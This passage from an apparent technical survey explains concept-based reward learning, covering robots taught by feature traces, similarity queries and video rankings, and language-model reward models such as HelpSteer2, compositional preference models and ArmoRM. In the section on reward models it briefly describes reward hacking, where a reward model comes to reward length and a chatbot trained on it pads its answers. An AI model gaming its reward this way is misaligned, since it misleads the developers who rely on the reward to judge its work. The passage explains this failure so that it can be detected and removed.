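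Participants rated the method on seven-point scales, and the researchers tested the answers against the neutral score of 4. People generally found it easy to think of traces, felt they understood how the traces affected the result, and believed they had taught successfully. There was weaker evidence that teaching took little effort, time or stress. Several participants blamed the mouse, and one wrote that controlling the arm by hand "would have been a lot easier". Seeing the learned concepts tended to make people more confident that they had taught well. The researchers caution that study participants may be inclined to answer positively.

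Participants who beat the average on all three concepts rated themselves more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw what it had learned. A robot could perhaps ask for more traces when a teacher is doubtful.

The study's main limitation is that the researchers told participants which concepts to teach. An owner has to work out for herself what bothers her, such as the mug's distance from the laptop.

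### Similarity queries

Sometimes the owner can't break down what she cares about into separate concepts. She may dislike a path, for example, without being able to say why. Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning (SIRL) is a method for such cases. The owner sees three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. She may well pick two paths that run along opposite sides of the table if both keep the mug upright and well away from the laptop. From many such choices, the robot can learn which differences matter to her.

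A person comparing only two trajectories would have to decide how alike they must be to count as similar, but she doesn't need that threshold when comparing three.

A network φ turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, six in the experiments. The distance d between two trajectories is the squared distance between their lists. For a trajectory A, the similar one P and the odd one out N, the loss is

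max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

where α is a margin. Suppose α is 1, the similar pair are at distance 4, and A and N are at distance 1. The loss is then 4 − 1 + 1 = 4. Once training has moved the similar pair to distance 1 and N to distance 3, the loss is 0, and this triplet no longer changes the network. Since neither member of the similar pair is special, the method adds the same loss with A and P swapped.

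The owner then chooses the trajectory she prefers from each pair in the usual way, and a second network learns her reward from the six numbers. Another person with different preferences can reuse the same six numbers, and only the second network has to change.

Bobu and colleagues (2023) tested this with a simulated person in a small grid world and on a simulated Jaco arm, where each trajectory consists of 2,037 numbers. Four concepts mattered in each environment, and the simulated person picked the two trajectories whose concept values were closest. To check whether the six numbers contained the concepts, they fitted a linear formula to predict the true concept values from those numbers and measured its error on new trajectories.

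With 1,000 queries, SIRL's numbers predicted the concepts better than any alternative, and rewards built on them also predicted new preferences better. The alternatives included networks that learned to compress trajectories without human input and networks that learned from the same number of preference comparisons. But with only 100 queries on the arm, the rewards were no better than chance unless the network had first learned to compress trajectories. A randomly initialised network was often a better starting point than one trained on preference comparisons. The researchers suggest that preference training picks up features that merely correlate with what people like, and that starting with a wrong bias is worse than starting without one.

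The user study was simpler, with two concepts (distance from the table and from the laptop) and ten participants aged 20 to 28, most with technical backgrounds. Each participant answered 100 similarity queries, and the researchers trained one shared network on all 1,000 answers. Each participant then got a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that required the robot to stay high above the table, and made 100 preference comparisons.

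The shared network predicted the true concepts twice as well as a random one. It also led to more accurate predictions of people's preferences, but the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. The results were almost the same for a participant whose similarity answers weren't used in training. So a robot's maker could collect these answers from many people in advance, and a new owner would only have to teach the robot her preferences.

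Some participants had trouble when both concepts changed at once. Suppose the first two paths are equally high above the table, while the last two pass equally close to the laptop. Which pair seems more alike depends on whether height or distance from the laptop matters more to the person, but similarity queries are supposed to leave out these weights. The three-dimensional scene was also misleading on a flat screen, and some people judged the same paths differently from different angles.

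As in the feature-trace study, the researchers told participants which concepts were relevant, and they admit that they almost "engineered" what people had in mind. Similarity queries are meant for people who can't name their concepts, but this study doesn't show how well the queries work for such people.

### Ranking videos

Traces and similarity queries both worked from coordinates, but a home robot mostly has a camera. Robots commonly process images with a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs. It turns each picture into a list of numbers, many of which are unrelated to what the owner wants. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adjusts this network to the person with a method called RAPL (Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning).

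The person ranks three videos of the task from best to worst. The network then learns a distance d that is smaller between the best and middle videos than between the best and worst. Training uses the Bradley–Terry rule, with d(best, worst) − d(best, middle) in place of the difference between rewards. The method computes d by optimal transport, which matches the frames of one video to those of the other so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible. Training changes only the network's last layer, which outputs 32 numbers for each frame.

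RAPL gives the robot more reward the better its frames match those of a video that shows the task done as the person likes, and it uses no concept weights. It uses the rankings only to learn what counts as a match. If the person wants two objects pushed together, a frame in which the robot pushes only one of them should be a poor match, even if an ordinary image network would represent it almost identically.

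Tian and colleagues tested this preference with a simulated Franka arm and a simulated person who ranked 150 sets of three videos. With RAPL, the robot succeeded in about 70% of attempts, comparable to a robot trained on the true reward. No other visual reward led to a success rate much above 10%. One of these was a network that learned a reward directly from the same rankings and attended to irrelevant parts of the image. Doubling its data to 300 rankings helped, but RAPL still outperformed it by 75%. With 25 rankings, RAPL succeeded about 45% of the time.

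The learned reward still matched the true one only moderately well. Over 100 videos, the average rank correlation between them was 0.59, where 1 would mean that they ordered the moments of a video identically. For the reward learned directly from rankings, it was 0.38. A moderately accurate reward was evidently enough for this task. It also carried over, without any new rankings, to a different model of robot arm, where the correlation was 0.47.

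*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on real robots with feedback from real people. The tasks were picking up a bag of chips by its edges without crushing them, picking up a cup, and putting a fork in a bowl. Collecting 200 human rankings for one task took about a day, so the researchers used only 20. They used the reward learned from these to rank many more of the robot's attempts automatically, then trained the robot on those artificial rankings. They report that this needed a fifth of the human preference data.

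RAPL's rankings reflect both what a person notices and what she wants, which SIRL is meant to separate. If she doesn't care about the laptop in this task, her rankings don't train the network to represent it. She may have to rank more videos when she wants something else.

### Concepts without names

Similarity queries and video rankings save the owner from naming her concepts, but the numbers they produce have no names either.

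| Method | What the person does | What the machine learns |
|---|---|---|
| Feature trace | Moves the robot from more of a concept to less | One score for each named concept |
| Similarity query | Picks the two most similar of three trajectories | Six unnamed numbers per trajectory |
| Video ranking | Ranks three videos from best to worst | 32 unnamed numbers per frame |

None of SIRL's six numbers is likely to stand for nearness or tilt alone. SIRL's loss depends only on distances between trajectories, and those distances stay the same if all the points are rotated together. If the first number measured nearness and the second measured tilt, rotating both by 45 degrees would make each a mixture of the two, yet every similarity answer would fit exactly as well as before. The network can therefore learn from the answers that two things matter to the owner, but not which direction represents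 which. In the user study, the researchers saw a hint that the network had entangled the two concepts.

By looking at such a reward, an owner could not spot a mistake like the +1 on tilt in the earlier example, because no single number represents tilt. SIRL also uses a neural network for the second step, so she has no list of weights to read. With a traced concept, she can at least use a map of its scores around the laptop to check whether they are highest in the right place.

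The owner could recover the concepts' names with more work. To test SIRL, Bobu and colleagues fitted linear formulas that turn its six numbers into named concepts, but fitting them requires trajectories with known concept values, which someone in a real home would have to label. Answering the similarity questions might also help the owner name a concept herself. If she notices that she keeps grouping together the paths that cross her notebook, she can name that concept and teach it with a few traces.

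## How are concepts weighed, and how is a missing one noticed?

Once a robot can score nearness and tilt, it has to learn how much each one matters and whether more of it is better or worse. A few demonstrations can be enough if they reflect everything the owner cares about, but often they don't. She may have forgotten about the laptop while concentrating on keeping the mug upright, or been steering around a notebook that the robot has no concept of.

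### Fitting weights to demonstrations

The usual model of a demonstrator is called noisily rational. It assumes that people tend to choose trajectories with a high reward but don't always find the best one. The probability that a person demonstrates trajectory τ is

P(τ) = e^(βR(τ)) / Σ e^(βR(τ′)), summed over every trajectory τ′ she could have chosen

where R is the total reward and β is how consistently she follows it. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is very large she nearly always chooses the best trajectory. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight, so the standard fitting method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, simply sets β to 1.

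Bobu and colleagues (2022) adjust the weights in small steps that make the demonstrations more probable. When the reward is a weighted sum of concepts, each step is

w ← w + α (Φ_demo − Φ_expected)

Here Φ_demo lists the average concept totals in the demonstrations, Φ_expected lists the averages predicted by the current weights, and α sets the step size. If the owner's paths have less nearness than the current reward predicts, the weight on nearness goes down. The steps stop when the two sets of totals match, which was also the goal of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. A real robot can't list every possible path, so it estimates the expected totals from a sample of paths that score well under the current weights. It draws a new sample after each step.

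(The 2022 paper prints a minus sign where the formula above has a plus. A minus is correct for a cost, which the robot tries to keep low, but with a reward it would push every weight the wrong way.)

Suppose the robot starts with both weights at zero, and paths A and B from the mug example are the only ones available. Both paths are then equally probable, so each expected total is halfway between A's total and B's. The owner demonstrates B, and α is 1.

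| | Nearness | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Totals in the demonstration (path B) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Expected totals (average of A and B) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Change in weight | −0.3 | +0.2 |

The weight on nearness has moved the right way, but the robot now wrongly rewards tilt, as in the earlier example of a single comparison between A and B. Each further demonstration of B moves the weights in the same direction, so the false reward for tilt keeps growing.

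She can repair this with a demonstration in which only tilt varies. Suppose path C matches B except that its tilt is 0.1, and she demonstrates C when those two paths are the only options. The current weights give B a probability of 0.52, so the expected tilt is 0.308. C's tilt is 0.208 lower, so the weight on tilt drops from 0.2 to just below zero. The weight on nearness doesn't change because both paths have the same nearness. A second demonstration of C takes the weight on tilt to about −0.21.

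If she chose the better path every time, the fitted weights in this small example would grow without limit, because larger weights would always make her choices slightly more probable. Her inconsistency determines how large the weights are. If she demonstrates B rather than A 69% of the time, and C rather than B 60% of the time, the only weights that match both rates are about −2 and −1, her true weights.

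People can also teach weights by pushing the robot's arm while it works. The robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push to estimate the path the person wanted. It then applies the same rule, with the bent path as the demonstration and the planned path as the expectation. Bobu and colleagues changed only one weight per push, for the concept that the push changed most, because earlier research had found that people correct one concept at a time more easily.

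### Why a weight can come out wrong

Suppose the robot has watched ten demonstrations, and its weight on nearness to the laptop is still close to zero. The laptop may be an old one that the owner doesn't mind splashing, in which case the weight is right. Or she may care about the laptop but have been too busy keeping the mug level to steer around it consistently, in which case the robot needs more demonstrations. Or she may have been steering around the notebook, so that her distance from the laptop varied almost at random, in which case the robot needs a new concept.

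*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) models inattention by giving each concept its own β, which measures how much attention the person paid to it. The probability of a demonstration then depends on each concept's weight only through the product of that weight and the concept's β. If the person paid no attention to nearness, its β is 0 and every weight on nearness fits the demonstrations equally well, so the weight can't be recovered from them.

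### Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying

Merker and colleagues' method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), looks for neglected concepts and asks about them. It relies on people keeping steady whatever they are trying to control. Someone who attends to tilt holds the mug at about the same angle in every demonstration, but if she isn't thinking about the distance from the laptop, it varies widely.

Some concepts naturally vary more than others, so the researchers first simulate demonstrators who attend to different combinations of concepts. They record how much each concept varies when the demonstrator attends to it and when she doesn't. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of every set of concepts that the real person might have neglected.

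Suppose that the variance the robot observes in nearness is eight times as likely if the owner neglected nearness as if she attended to it. The variance in tilt is five times as likely if she attended to tilt. (These numbers are invented.) If all the sets were equally probable to begin with, the result is:

| Concepts she neglected | Relative likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9% |
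| Nearness | 8 | 74% |
| Tilt | 0.2 | 2% |
| Both | 1.6 | 15% |

The robot picks the most probable set and uses it to fill in a template, producing a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop". It then asks for a few more demonstrations that focus on what it is uncertain about.

Concepts that nobody cares about also vary a lot, so the robot would waste questions on them. The number of sets doubles with every added concept. ASQ therefore uses a language model, GPT-5.2 in the experiments, to remove concepts that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. This makes the method less suitable for an owner with unusual concerns, because the model may remove the concepts she cares about before the robot has looked at her demonstrations.

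Finally, ASQ fits the weights to both sets of demonstrations. When the owner concentrates on the laptop, she will probably be less careful about tilt, and a robot that pooled all her demonstrations could infer that tilt matters less. ASQ avoids this by assuming a high β for the concepts she attended to in each set and a low β for the rest. The weight on tilt then comes mostly from her first demonstrations, and the weight on nearness mostly from the later ones.

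The researchers first tested ASQ on a simulated Jaco arm carrying a coffee cup. Four concepts mattered: distance from a laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and tilt. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these, followed by up to five more. The researchers scored the learned reward by averaging the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest.

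Whichever single concept the demonstrator had neglected, ASQ did better than asking about random concepts and came close to a version that was given the neglected concept in advance. It still had an advantage when she had neglected two concepts, though the size of the advantage depended on the pair. Adding four irrelevant concepts, such as distance from a fork, didn't remove the benefit, because GPT-5.2 filtered them out. Neglecting height above the table did little harm, because paths that were good on the other three concepts tended to be low anyway.

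The simulated demonstrators suited the method very well because they either attended to a concept or ignored it completely, like the demonstrators the researchers had used to learn what neglect looks like. Real people's attention probably drifts within a single movement.

A study with 12 people and a real Franka arm tested whether the question helps. It did not test whether the robot can find the right concept to ask about, because the researchers made sure it always named the right one. They also told participants all four objectives beforehand. In one condition, the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance. In another, it first showed the path it would take under its current reward, and in the third it named the concept it was uncertain about. In every condition, participants gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected concepts (distance from the laptop and distance from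 a person).

The researchers combined these with a fixed set of initial demonstrations and measured how much the true reward changed, on a scale where 1 is the full range of the test trajectories. It rose by 0.021 when the robot named the concept, but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its path. The advantage of naming the concept was statistically significant, though the 0.021 rise is small.

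Most of this advantage seems to come from the reweighting. The researchers reweighted only the demonstrations that followed a named concept, because those were the only ones where they knew what the participant was supposed to concentrate on. Without reweighting, the same demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017, about as much as in the other two conditions. When the researchers reweighted the demonstrations from all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. So naming a concept may help mainly by letting the robot interpret the demonstration that follows, rather than by making that demonstration much better.

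Participants followed the request. They mostly reported emphasising the named concept, whereas after watching the robot's path they often misjudged which concept it had wrong. But they understood the request in two ways, with some showing the robot a safe working distance from the laptop and others moving the mug as far away as they could. Their distance from the person also varied more, with the standard deviation between participants rising from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with it.

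Naming the concept did not significantly reduce participants' workload, and they didn't clearly prefer it. Five liked it best, five preferred seeing the robot's path, and two preferred no guidance. Some of those who preferred seeing the path said it gave them something concrete to correct.

With ASQ, the robot doesn't ask whether a concept matters to the person. The researchers suggest adding this question before the robot requests more demonstrations. It would be an easy way to find out that the owner doesn't care about her old laptop.

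### Noticing that no known concept fits

With ASQ, the robot can only ask about concepts it already has. To discover that it lacks a concept of the notebook, it has to detect that it can't explain what the owner is doing. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) estimated a single β for all the concepts together, which they call "situational confidence", instead of fixing it at 1. β is high if some combination of known concepts explains her behaviour, and low if her behaviour looks random under every combination. A low β therefore suggests that a concept is missing. The researchers hold the overall size of the weights fixed, because large weights could otherwise offset a low β.

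In their first study, 12 people guided a Jaco arm holding a cup of coffee. The robot knew three concepts: efficient movement, height above the table and distance from a laptop. It considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. When people avoided the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations made the robot highly confident in the correct weights. The researchers then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a concept the robot lacked. The robot's belief spread over all 19 combinations, as it should have, mostly at the lowest values of β.

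This estimate fails when a known concept coincides with the missing one. The researchers repeated the test from a different starting position, where some paths that avoided the person's body also kept well away from the laptop. One of these paths led the robot to infer with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants took paths that ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence was lower when it used all 12 demonstrations. A robot therefore needs varied demonstrations to notice a missing concept, just as it does to find the right weights.

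The robot can also have low confidence in a concept it does have. When people were asked to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. Under the researchers' formula, the best path went straight down and then stayed just above the table. A typical demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt, and the robot could identify the right weights clearly only once it had all 12 demonstrations.

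The researchers developed a faster estimate for corrections, because the robot has to respond while the person is still pushing it. Let u be her push, and let u\* be the smallest push that would have changed the known concepts by the same amount. The estimate is

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ sets how much the model assumes people want to avoid effort. Suppose the robot knows only height above the table, and the owner twists its wrist to level the mug. This also lowers the arm slightly. A light push straight down would have lowered it just as much, so height explains very little of her effort. If k is 7, λ is 1 and her push has a squared size of 10, β̂ is 3.5 when the smallest push has a squared size of 9, but only 0.39 when it has a squared size of 1.

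The robot uses this number to estimate the probability that its known concepts explain the push, and scales its change in weights accordingly. To calibrate the estimate, the researchers needed recorded corrections for which they already knew whether the robot had the relevant concept.

Another 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot had the relevant concept, scaling the updates made no significant difference. When it lacked the concept, the scaled updates brought its path significantly closer to the desired one, and participants noticed less unintended learning. But their ratings of how well the robot understood and completed the task didn't differ significantly between the two methods. This makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push that its concepts don't account for avoids learning something false but still hasn't learned how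 to hold the cup.

Bobu and colleagues (2022) added a way to learn the missing concept. When the estimate falls below a threshold, their robot asks for feature traces of whatever the person was trying to correct. She has just made the correction, so she can probably say what bothered her. The robot adds the new concept to its list with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to update the weight.

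A low estimate can also have other causes, such as a clumsy push or a noisily rational model that describes her badly. According to the 2020 paper, the method can't distinguish a bad model of the person from a missing concept. A missing concept also gets harder to notice as the list of concepts grows, because some combination is more likely to fit a push by accident.

### Asking which concepts drove a choice

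A robot can also ask people directly what mattered to them. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, a person compares two car trajectories and then names the concept most responsible for her choice. The method assumes that the more a concept contributed to her choice, the more likely she is to name it. A concept's contribution depends on its weight and on how much the two trajectories differ in it.

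In the mug example, nearness contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 to the difference between A and B, and tilt contributes 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. If the same kind of exponential rule applies with β = 1, the owner names nearness about 69% of the time. This answer is evidence against the faulty reward that ignores nearness and rewards tilt. But it doesn't settle the sign of the weight on tilt, because nearness also contributes more under the weights of −0.3 and +0.2 from the first demonstration.

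The researchers tested the method with simulated users, seven driving concepts and up to 40 questions. The robot learned more accurate rewards when it also asked about concepts, even when the simulated answers were noisy. In a pilot with a few real users, β for the comparisons rose from 1.6 to 5.65 when people also had to name a concept. For two trajectories whose rewards differ by 0.5, this would raise the chance of choosing the better one from 69% to 94%. Having to give a reason may make people compare more carefully, but the algorithm also chose pairs that differed in only a few concepts, which are easier to compare. In a later lab study, people preferred the car that had learned from both kinds of question.

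Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, also learn from what people leave out. If the owner prefers B to A and mentions only the laptop, they infer that tilt didn't matter for this choice. They then create a new comparison by swapping the two paths' tilt values, and assume that she would still choose the path farther from the laptop. If both weights start at zero, the original comparison changes the laptop weight by −0.3 and the tilt weight by +0.2, while the swapped one changes them by −0.3 and −0.2. The tilt changes cancel out, so the method doesn't learn a false reward for tilt. With six concepts, an answer that mentions only one can produce 31 additional comparisons.

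But the owner does mind tilt, though less than nearness, and this swap would leave its weight at zero instead of −1. A swap can also change which path she prefers. Suppose she chooses a path with nearness 0.4 and tilt 0.1 over one with 0.5 for both, and again mentions only the laptop. Swapping the tilt values makes her prefer the second path, with a reward of −1.1 against −1.3, but the method still records a preference for the first.

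The method also asks which option is better on each concept separately. Peng and colleagues tested it on a game in which people choose mushrooms by six properties, such as colour and smell. When the answers were simulated, it needed fewer comparisons to learn an accurate reward than a method that used only overall choices, and it helped most when few properties mattered. It also did better in a flight-booking task, where GPT-4 turned real people's descriptions of what they wanted, such as "the fewest number of stops", into a list of relevant concepts.

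In a study with 36 people, the learned rewards were again more accurate, especially when few properties mattered. However, the researchers gave participants a reward function and told them to choose mushrooms accordingly. People can evidently explain a preference they have just read, but they may find it harder to say what drives their own choices.

The extra questions didn't seem to take much effort. People who answered questions about each property and also gave descriptions didn't take significantly longer than people who only chose between mushrooms, and were no more frustrated. People who answered the questions without giving descriptions did take longer and were more frustrated, even though they had less to do than those who gave both. Each group had only 12 people, so these comparisons are weak evidence.

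Both methods restrict people to concepts that the machine already has, so neither lets the owner name her notebook as the reason. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* lets her answer "I don't know", but its model treats that answer as a sign that the known concepts contributed about equally.

### Concepts proposed by language models

A language model could add concepts to the list before the owner has to correct anything. Given a description of the task, it might suggest that a robot carrying a full mug should avoid paper as well as electronics. Merker and colleagues mention this as an alternative to writing concepts by hand or teaching them, and cite a 2024 paper by Peng, Li and colleagues, *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*. In their own experiments, Merker and colleagues used GPT-5.2 only to choose from a list they had written. Deciding that a laptop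 matters more than a fork when carrying coffee is much easier than thinking of a missing concept such as the notebook.

Even a good suggestion only names a concept, so someone still has to write a function that scores nearness to the notebook, or teach it with labels or traces. A language model is also most likely to suggest what people in general would mind. If the owner's objection is personal, such as disliking it when the arm passes behind her, the first evidence will probably be a push that the robot can't explain. The robot could then ask a language model for possible reasons and let her choose among them. Her confirmation would matter because a suggested concept can fit a single push by coincidence, as the laptop did for people who were protecting their clothes.

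## How do concept-based reward models for language models work?

A chatbot's concept scores have to come from ratings of text, because nobody can physically demonstrate a concept like honesty. A robot's owner, by comparison, can show it what nearness means by moving its arm. People sometimes provide the ratings, but more often other language models do. The reward is still a weighted sum of the concept scores. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers mainly changed who rated the concepts, and they also let the weights vary with the question.

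### What a reward model does

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training from human feedback as a system with three parts. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The reward model replaces human judgement in this last step, so its errors also affect what the language model learns.

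A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and its answer, then train the model on preference comparisons with the Bradley–Terry rule.

That single number doesn't show why an answer scored well. Longer answers tend to be more helpful, for example, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself, and a chatbot trained on it then pads its answers. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example of a reward that is 40% for helpfulness and 60% for length. A developer who saw this split would notice the problem and could remove the part for length. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) points out that the usual reward model also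 doesn't show how certain it is.

### HelpSteer2 and ratings from people

The most direct way to get concept scores for text is to ask people for them. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,000 people in the United States to rate 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts. The raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and two more rated it if the first three disagreed strongly about its helpfulness.

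On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, raters' agreement was initially 0.47 for helpfulness and only 0.17 for coherence. Clearer guidelines and stricter checks helped, and the final figures were 0.79 and 0.43. But the researchers also kept only the three raters who agreed most on each answer, dropped answers on which those three still disagreed, and discarded about half of all the ratings in the process. The final figures therefore overstate how much people agree about what these words mean.

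The reward model outputs five numbers, one per concept, and training minimises the squared difference between these and the ratings. Ratings have an advantage over comparisons because a 4 for correctness is supposed to mean the same thing for every prompt. In comparison data, people only compare answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could score every answer to one prompt ten points higher without changing its predictions of which answers people prefer. An answer it scores 4 on one prompt may therefore be no better than an answer it scores 2 on another.

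To train a language model, the researchers combined the scores with fixed weights:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

An answer that scores 3, 4 and 4 on these concepts gets 6.95, while a more helpful but less correct one that scores 4, 2 and 4 gets 6.0. Complexity and verbosity have zero weight. The researchers chose these weights because they best separated good answers from bad ones in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, so RewardBench isn't an independent test of the weights.

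The weights also don't reliably show how much each concept matters. Helpfulness and correctness ratings had a correlation of 0.94, so moving weight from one to the other would hardly change the reward. A developer therefore shouldn't conclude that correctness matters more than helpfulness because its weight is 0.8 rather than 0.65. Verbosity had a correlation of just 0.06 with helpfulness, so the model can use it to represent length separately.

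RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and a reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the better answer higher. A reward model built on Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, got 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2. Nvidia's much larger Nemotron-4 340B got 92.0%, the best score on the leaderboard in June 2024. The same Llama model got 79.1% and 73.9% after training on two older datasets that lack HelpSteer2's ratings.

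The concepts probably don't explain most of this improvement, and careful labelling seems to matter more. The original HelpSteer dataset used the same five concepts, but each answer had one rater and the answers were weaker. Llama 3 70B scored only 66.1% after training on that dataset.

### Compositional preference models

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had already avoided human concept labels in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*. They wrote a question for each of 13 concepts, such as whether an answer is factually correct or easy to read, and asked a language model to rate answers from 1 to 10. They added the answer's length as a fourteenth concept. They then used logistic regression to fit the weights to people's preferences, which here amounts to the Bradley–Terry rule with a weighted sum of the concept scores as the reward. Because the concept scores need no training,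 the method learns only 14 weights, from up to 20,000 preference comparisons.

With so few weights, the model is less able to fit chance patterns in the data. Go and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate halves of the data and used one model from each pair to pick the best answer from a growing number of candidates. The two compositional models continued to agree about the chosen answers, while two ordinary reward models increasingly disagreed. Compositional models needed about 500 comparisons to become consistent.

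They also tested the quality of the chosen answers. The language model Flan-T5 wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a reward model picked one, and Claude 2 compared it with a random answer from the same 16. The table shows how often the picked answer won on prompts from a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant.

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, one overall score | 0.588 |
| One question about helpfulness, rated by Flan-T5 | 0.707 |
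| All 14 concepts, rated by Flan-T5 | 0.742 |
| All 14 concepts, rated by GPT-3.5 | 0.810 |

About three quarters of the gap between 0.588 and 0.742 comes from asking Flan-T5 a single question about helpfulness. Splitting the judgement into concepts adds only 0.035, roughly the standard error of either figure. Go and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model had too little data, and one trained on much more reached 0.829. On questions from online forums, 14 concepts rated by Flan-T5 scored 0.580 against the ordinary model's 0.564, a difference within the margin of error. No people judged the answers in any of these tests.

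The fitted weights are easy to read but hard to interpret:

| What a high score means | Weight with GPT-3.5 | Weight with Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factually correct | 0.187 | 0.227 |
| Easy to read | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Takes the user's context into account | 0.043 | 0.420 |

Both columns predict the same people's preferences, yet one rewards easy reading and the other penalises it. The concept scores are mostly correlated, as in HelpSteer2, so the regression can shift weight between them without losing much accuracy. The two language models may also interpret the questions differently. The name of the last concept, "fail-to-consider-context", is misleading because a high score means the answer does consider context. Someone who read only the name and the weight of 0.420 would think the model rewarded answers that fail to do so.

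### ArmoRM and weights that depend on the prompt

HelpSteer2 and the compositional models use the same weights for every question. This is too rigid for a chatbot, because safety should count heavily when someone asks about mixing cleaning chemicals and hardly at all when they ask for help with algebra. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore built ArmoRM, whose weights depend on the prompt.

ArmoRM starts from an ordinary reward model based on Llama 3 8B. The researchers froze this network and added a linear layer, trained on eight existing datasets, that predicts ratings for 19 concepts. Some of the ratings in these datasets were generated by GPT-4. A small gating network takes only the prompt as input and outputs 19 nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The researchers trained the gating network on preference comparisons while keeping everything else fixed.

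Since the weights can't be negative, the gating network has no way to penalise length. Most of the concept scores rise with verbosity, so the total would reward it. ArmoRM corrects each score before weighing it:

corrected score = score − λ × verbosity

Each concept has its own λ, which the researchers chose so that the corrected score no longer correlates with verbosity in UltraFeedback, a large collection of chatbot answers. Suppose λ is 0.3 for helpfulness. A long answer that scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity drops to 0.53, while a short one that scores 0.7 and 0.2 drops to 0.64 and now scores higher. The correction removes the correlation on average across UltraFeedback, but length can still affect the reward on particular kinds of prompts.

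On RewardBench, ArmoRM did better overall than the single-score model it started from:

| Category | ArmoRM | Single-score model |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.9 | 99.4 |
| Harder chat | 76.8 | 65.1 |
| Safety | 92.2 | 87.8 |
| Reasoning | 97.3 | 86.4 |
| Older test sets (half weight) | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Overall | 89.0 | 83.6 |

This put ArmoRM almost level with the 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model, which scored 89.3 by the same calculation. ArmoRM topped the RewardBench leaderboard when it came out, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026).

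A readable reward evidently doesn't have to be less accurate, but the comparison doesn't show that using concepts improved accuracy. ArmoRM also learned from the concept ratings and ten preference datasets, and that data might have improved a single-score model too. Another model of the same size, which compares two answers directly and uses no concepts, scored 85.7.

ArmoRM's structure doesn't make its underlying network easier to understand. *reward-lens* (2026) looked for six concepts, such as hedging and agreement, in the internal states of ArmoRM and Skywork, a single-score model, and found a direction for each concept in both. The strongest match between one of these directions and the reward was 0.34 for Skywork but 0.08 for ArmoRM, where 1 is a perfect match. ArmoRM's reward mixes many concepts, so a weak match with any one of them is unsurprising, but people therefore have to rely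 on the 19 named scores to interpret the reward.

### The Concept Bottleneck Reward Model

Laguna and colleagues object that some of ArmoRM's 19 concepts repeat each other, that different datasets supply labels for different concepts, and that its starting network had already been trained on the same preference data. They add that nobody had tested whether its concept scores were accurate, and that the method assumes all the concept labels already exist. Their own system, the Concept Bottleneck Reward Model, uses ten concepts with the same kind of label for each, and acquires those labels selectively.

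The ten concepts are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. An existing language model, Llama-2 7B, turns the prompt x and answer y into a list of numbers called an embedding. A small network then predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² for each concept. These describe a Gaussian (a bell curve) of plausible concept scores, which is wider when the prediction is more uncertain.

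The model compares two answers by subtracting their scores. For independent Gaussians, the means subtract and the variances add. Suppose answer A has a mean readability of 0.6 with variance 0.04, and answer B has a mean of 0.3 with variance 0.05. The difference then has a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.09, or a standard deviation of 0.3. Zero lies one standard deviation below the mean, so the model gives A about an 84% probability of being more readable.

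Another small network reads the prompt and produces the weights, as in ArmoRM. The reward is

r(x, y) = w(x) · c(x, y)

where w(x) lists the weights for this prompt and c(x, y) lists the concept scores. The formula allows negative weights, so the model can penalise verbosity without a separate correction.

Which of two answers is better can depend on the prompt. Suppose answer A scores 0.3 higher than answer B on correctness but 0.7 lower on readability, a concept difference of (0.3, −0.7). A may be better for a pharmacist asking about a maximum dose, who mostly needs a correct answer, while B may be better for a parent explaining thunder to a four-year-old, who mostly needs a readable one.

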